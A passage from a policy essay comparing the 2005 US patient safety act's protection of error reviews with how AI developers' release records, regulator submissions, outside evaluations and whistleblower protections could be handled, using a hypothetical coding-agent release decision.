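The 2005 act protects what people write after an error in order to learn from it. A doctor's assessment is open, even though it is an opinion, because the doctor wrote it to treat the patient. An AI developer following the act would therefore protect records according to why they were written, which is not quite the same as opening facts and protecting opinions.

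Under the same distinction, the invented coding agent's test results and the reasons for its release would be open, at least to regulators and courts. The company's inquiry into why it took six hours instead of one to cut off a misused account would be protected, and an engineer might admit in that inquiry that nobody had ever run a weekend drill. An outside body could collect such admissions from several developers and warn the others, as patient safety organizations are meant to do.

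Developers would probably prefer to protect their reasons for release too, since a doubt written in those does the most legal damage. Protection might make the reasons more candid, but after an accident nobody outside the company could use them to find out whether it had seen the danger. A law could copy the health department's approach and keep legally required records available to whoever is entitled to them, even if the company files them under "safety review".

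Protection from courts is only one way to limit a record's readers. The table compares four levels of disclosure for the original decision record.

| Level of disclosure | Who could detect a false record | What the author has to fear |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged internal review | Colleagues who took part in the decision | Managers and colleagues, or a judge who lifts the privilege |
| Confidential submission to a regulator | Officials, if they can demand test data and question staff | Fines, stricter conditions and leaks |
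| Access for an outside evaluator | Evaluators who can compare the record with internal data | Public criticism, and secrets reaching rivals |
| Full publication | Employees, customers, researchers and rivals, mostly without the internal data | Lawsuits, investors, rivals, and attackers who learn where the safeguards are weak |

The line about the competitor is most likely to survive in an internal review, because no investor or jury should see the review. But morbidity and mortality conferences suggest that people who feel safe from lawyers can still be afraid of their colleagues. An employee may find it harder to write that the chief executive doubted the one-hour figure if the chief executive will read the review. If everyone who was present prefers a kinder version, nobody else can correct it.

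A regulator must notice a false statement before it can punish it. The inspector general's reviewers found that hospitals had failed to report required cases by reading patients' charts, since the hospitals' own reports would never have revealed the failure. An AI regulator that reads only what companies submit could spot a contradiction, but not a missing objection from the security firm. To find one, it would need to pick some decisions, ask for the messages and votes behind them, and compare those with the submission.

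An outside evaluator can make that comparison if the company allows it, as Anthropic did for METR. But the evaluator will find an omitted doubt only if somebody wrote it down or will mention it in an interview. Evaluators may also soften their criticism if they need the company's permission to return, so a law guaranteeing their access would make them more independent.

Publication gives a record the most readers, but few of them have the evidence to check it. It also gives the author every fear in the table, and some of those fears are reasonable. A public statement that stolen accounts get around the identity checks would help criminals as well as researchers. Developers will probably do what the German clinicians could do and write one version for the public and another for colleagues. That is acceptable if a regulator or evaluator has both versions and can see what the company cut.

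### Employees who know that a record is false

When the public cannot read a record, employees are the people most likely to know that it is false. The 2005 act forbids a hospital to fire someone, deny them a promotion or otherwise punish them for reporting in good faith to a patient safety organization, or to the hospital so that it can pass the report on. An employee punished this way can sue to get the job back and recover lost pay.

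That protection covers only reports made into the confidential system. A nurse who believed the hospital had falsified a protected analysis and knowingly gave it to the patient's family could face a penalty of up to $10,000. The act exempts material given to the police about a suspected crime, and she could still tell the family what she had seen herself. A whistleblower law for AI companies would need to cover complaints that the confidential record itself is false, and name an outside official who may receive both the complaint and the record.

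California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers, but an employee can report a false record only after learning what is in it. In the coding agent decision, the committee voted 4 to 1 for release. If lawyers write the final submission and send it straight to the regulator, the member who voted against release may never learn that the lawyers reported the vote as "the safety committee reviewed the evidence and recommended release". The company could let everyone who took part in the decision read the final version and attach a signed disagreement, and the regulator could ask for the names of those who had read it.
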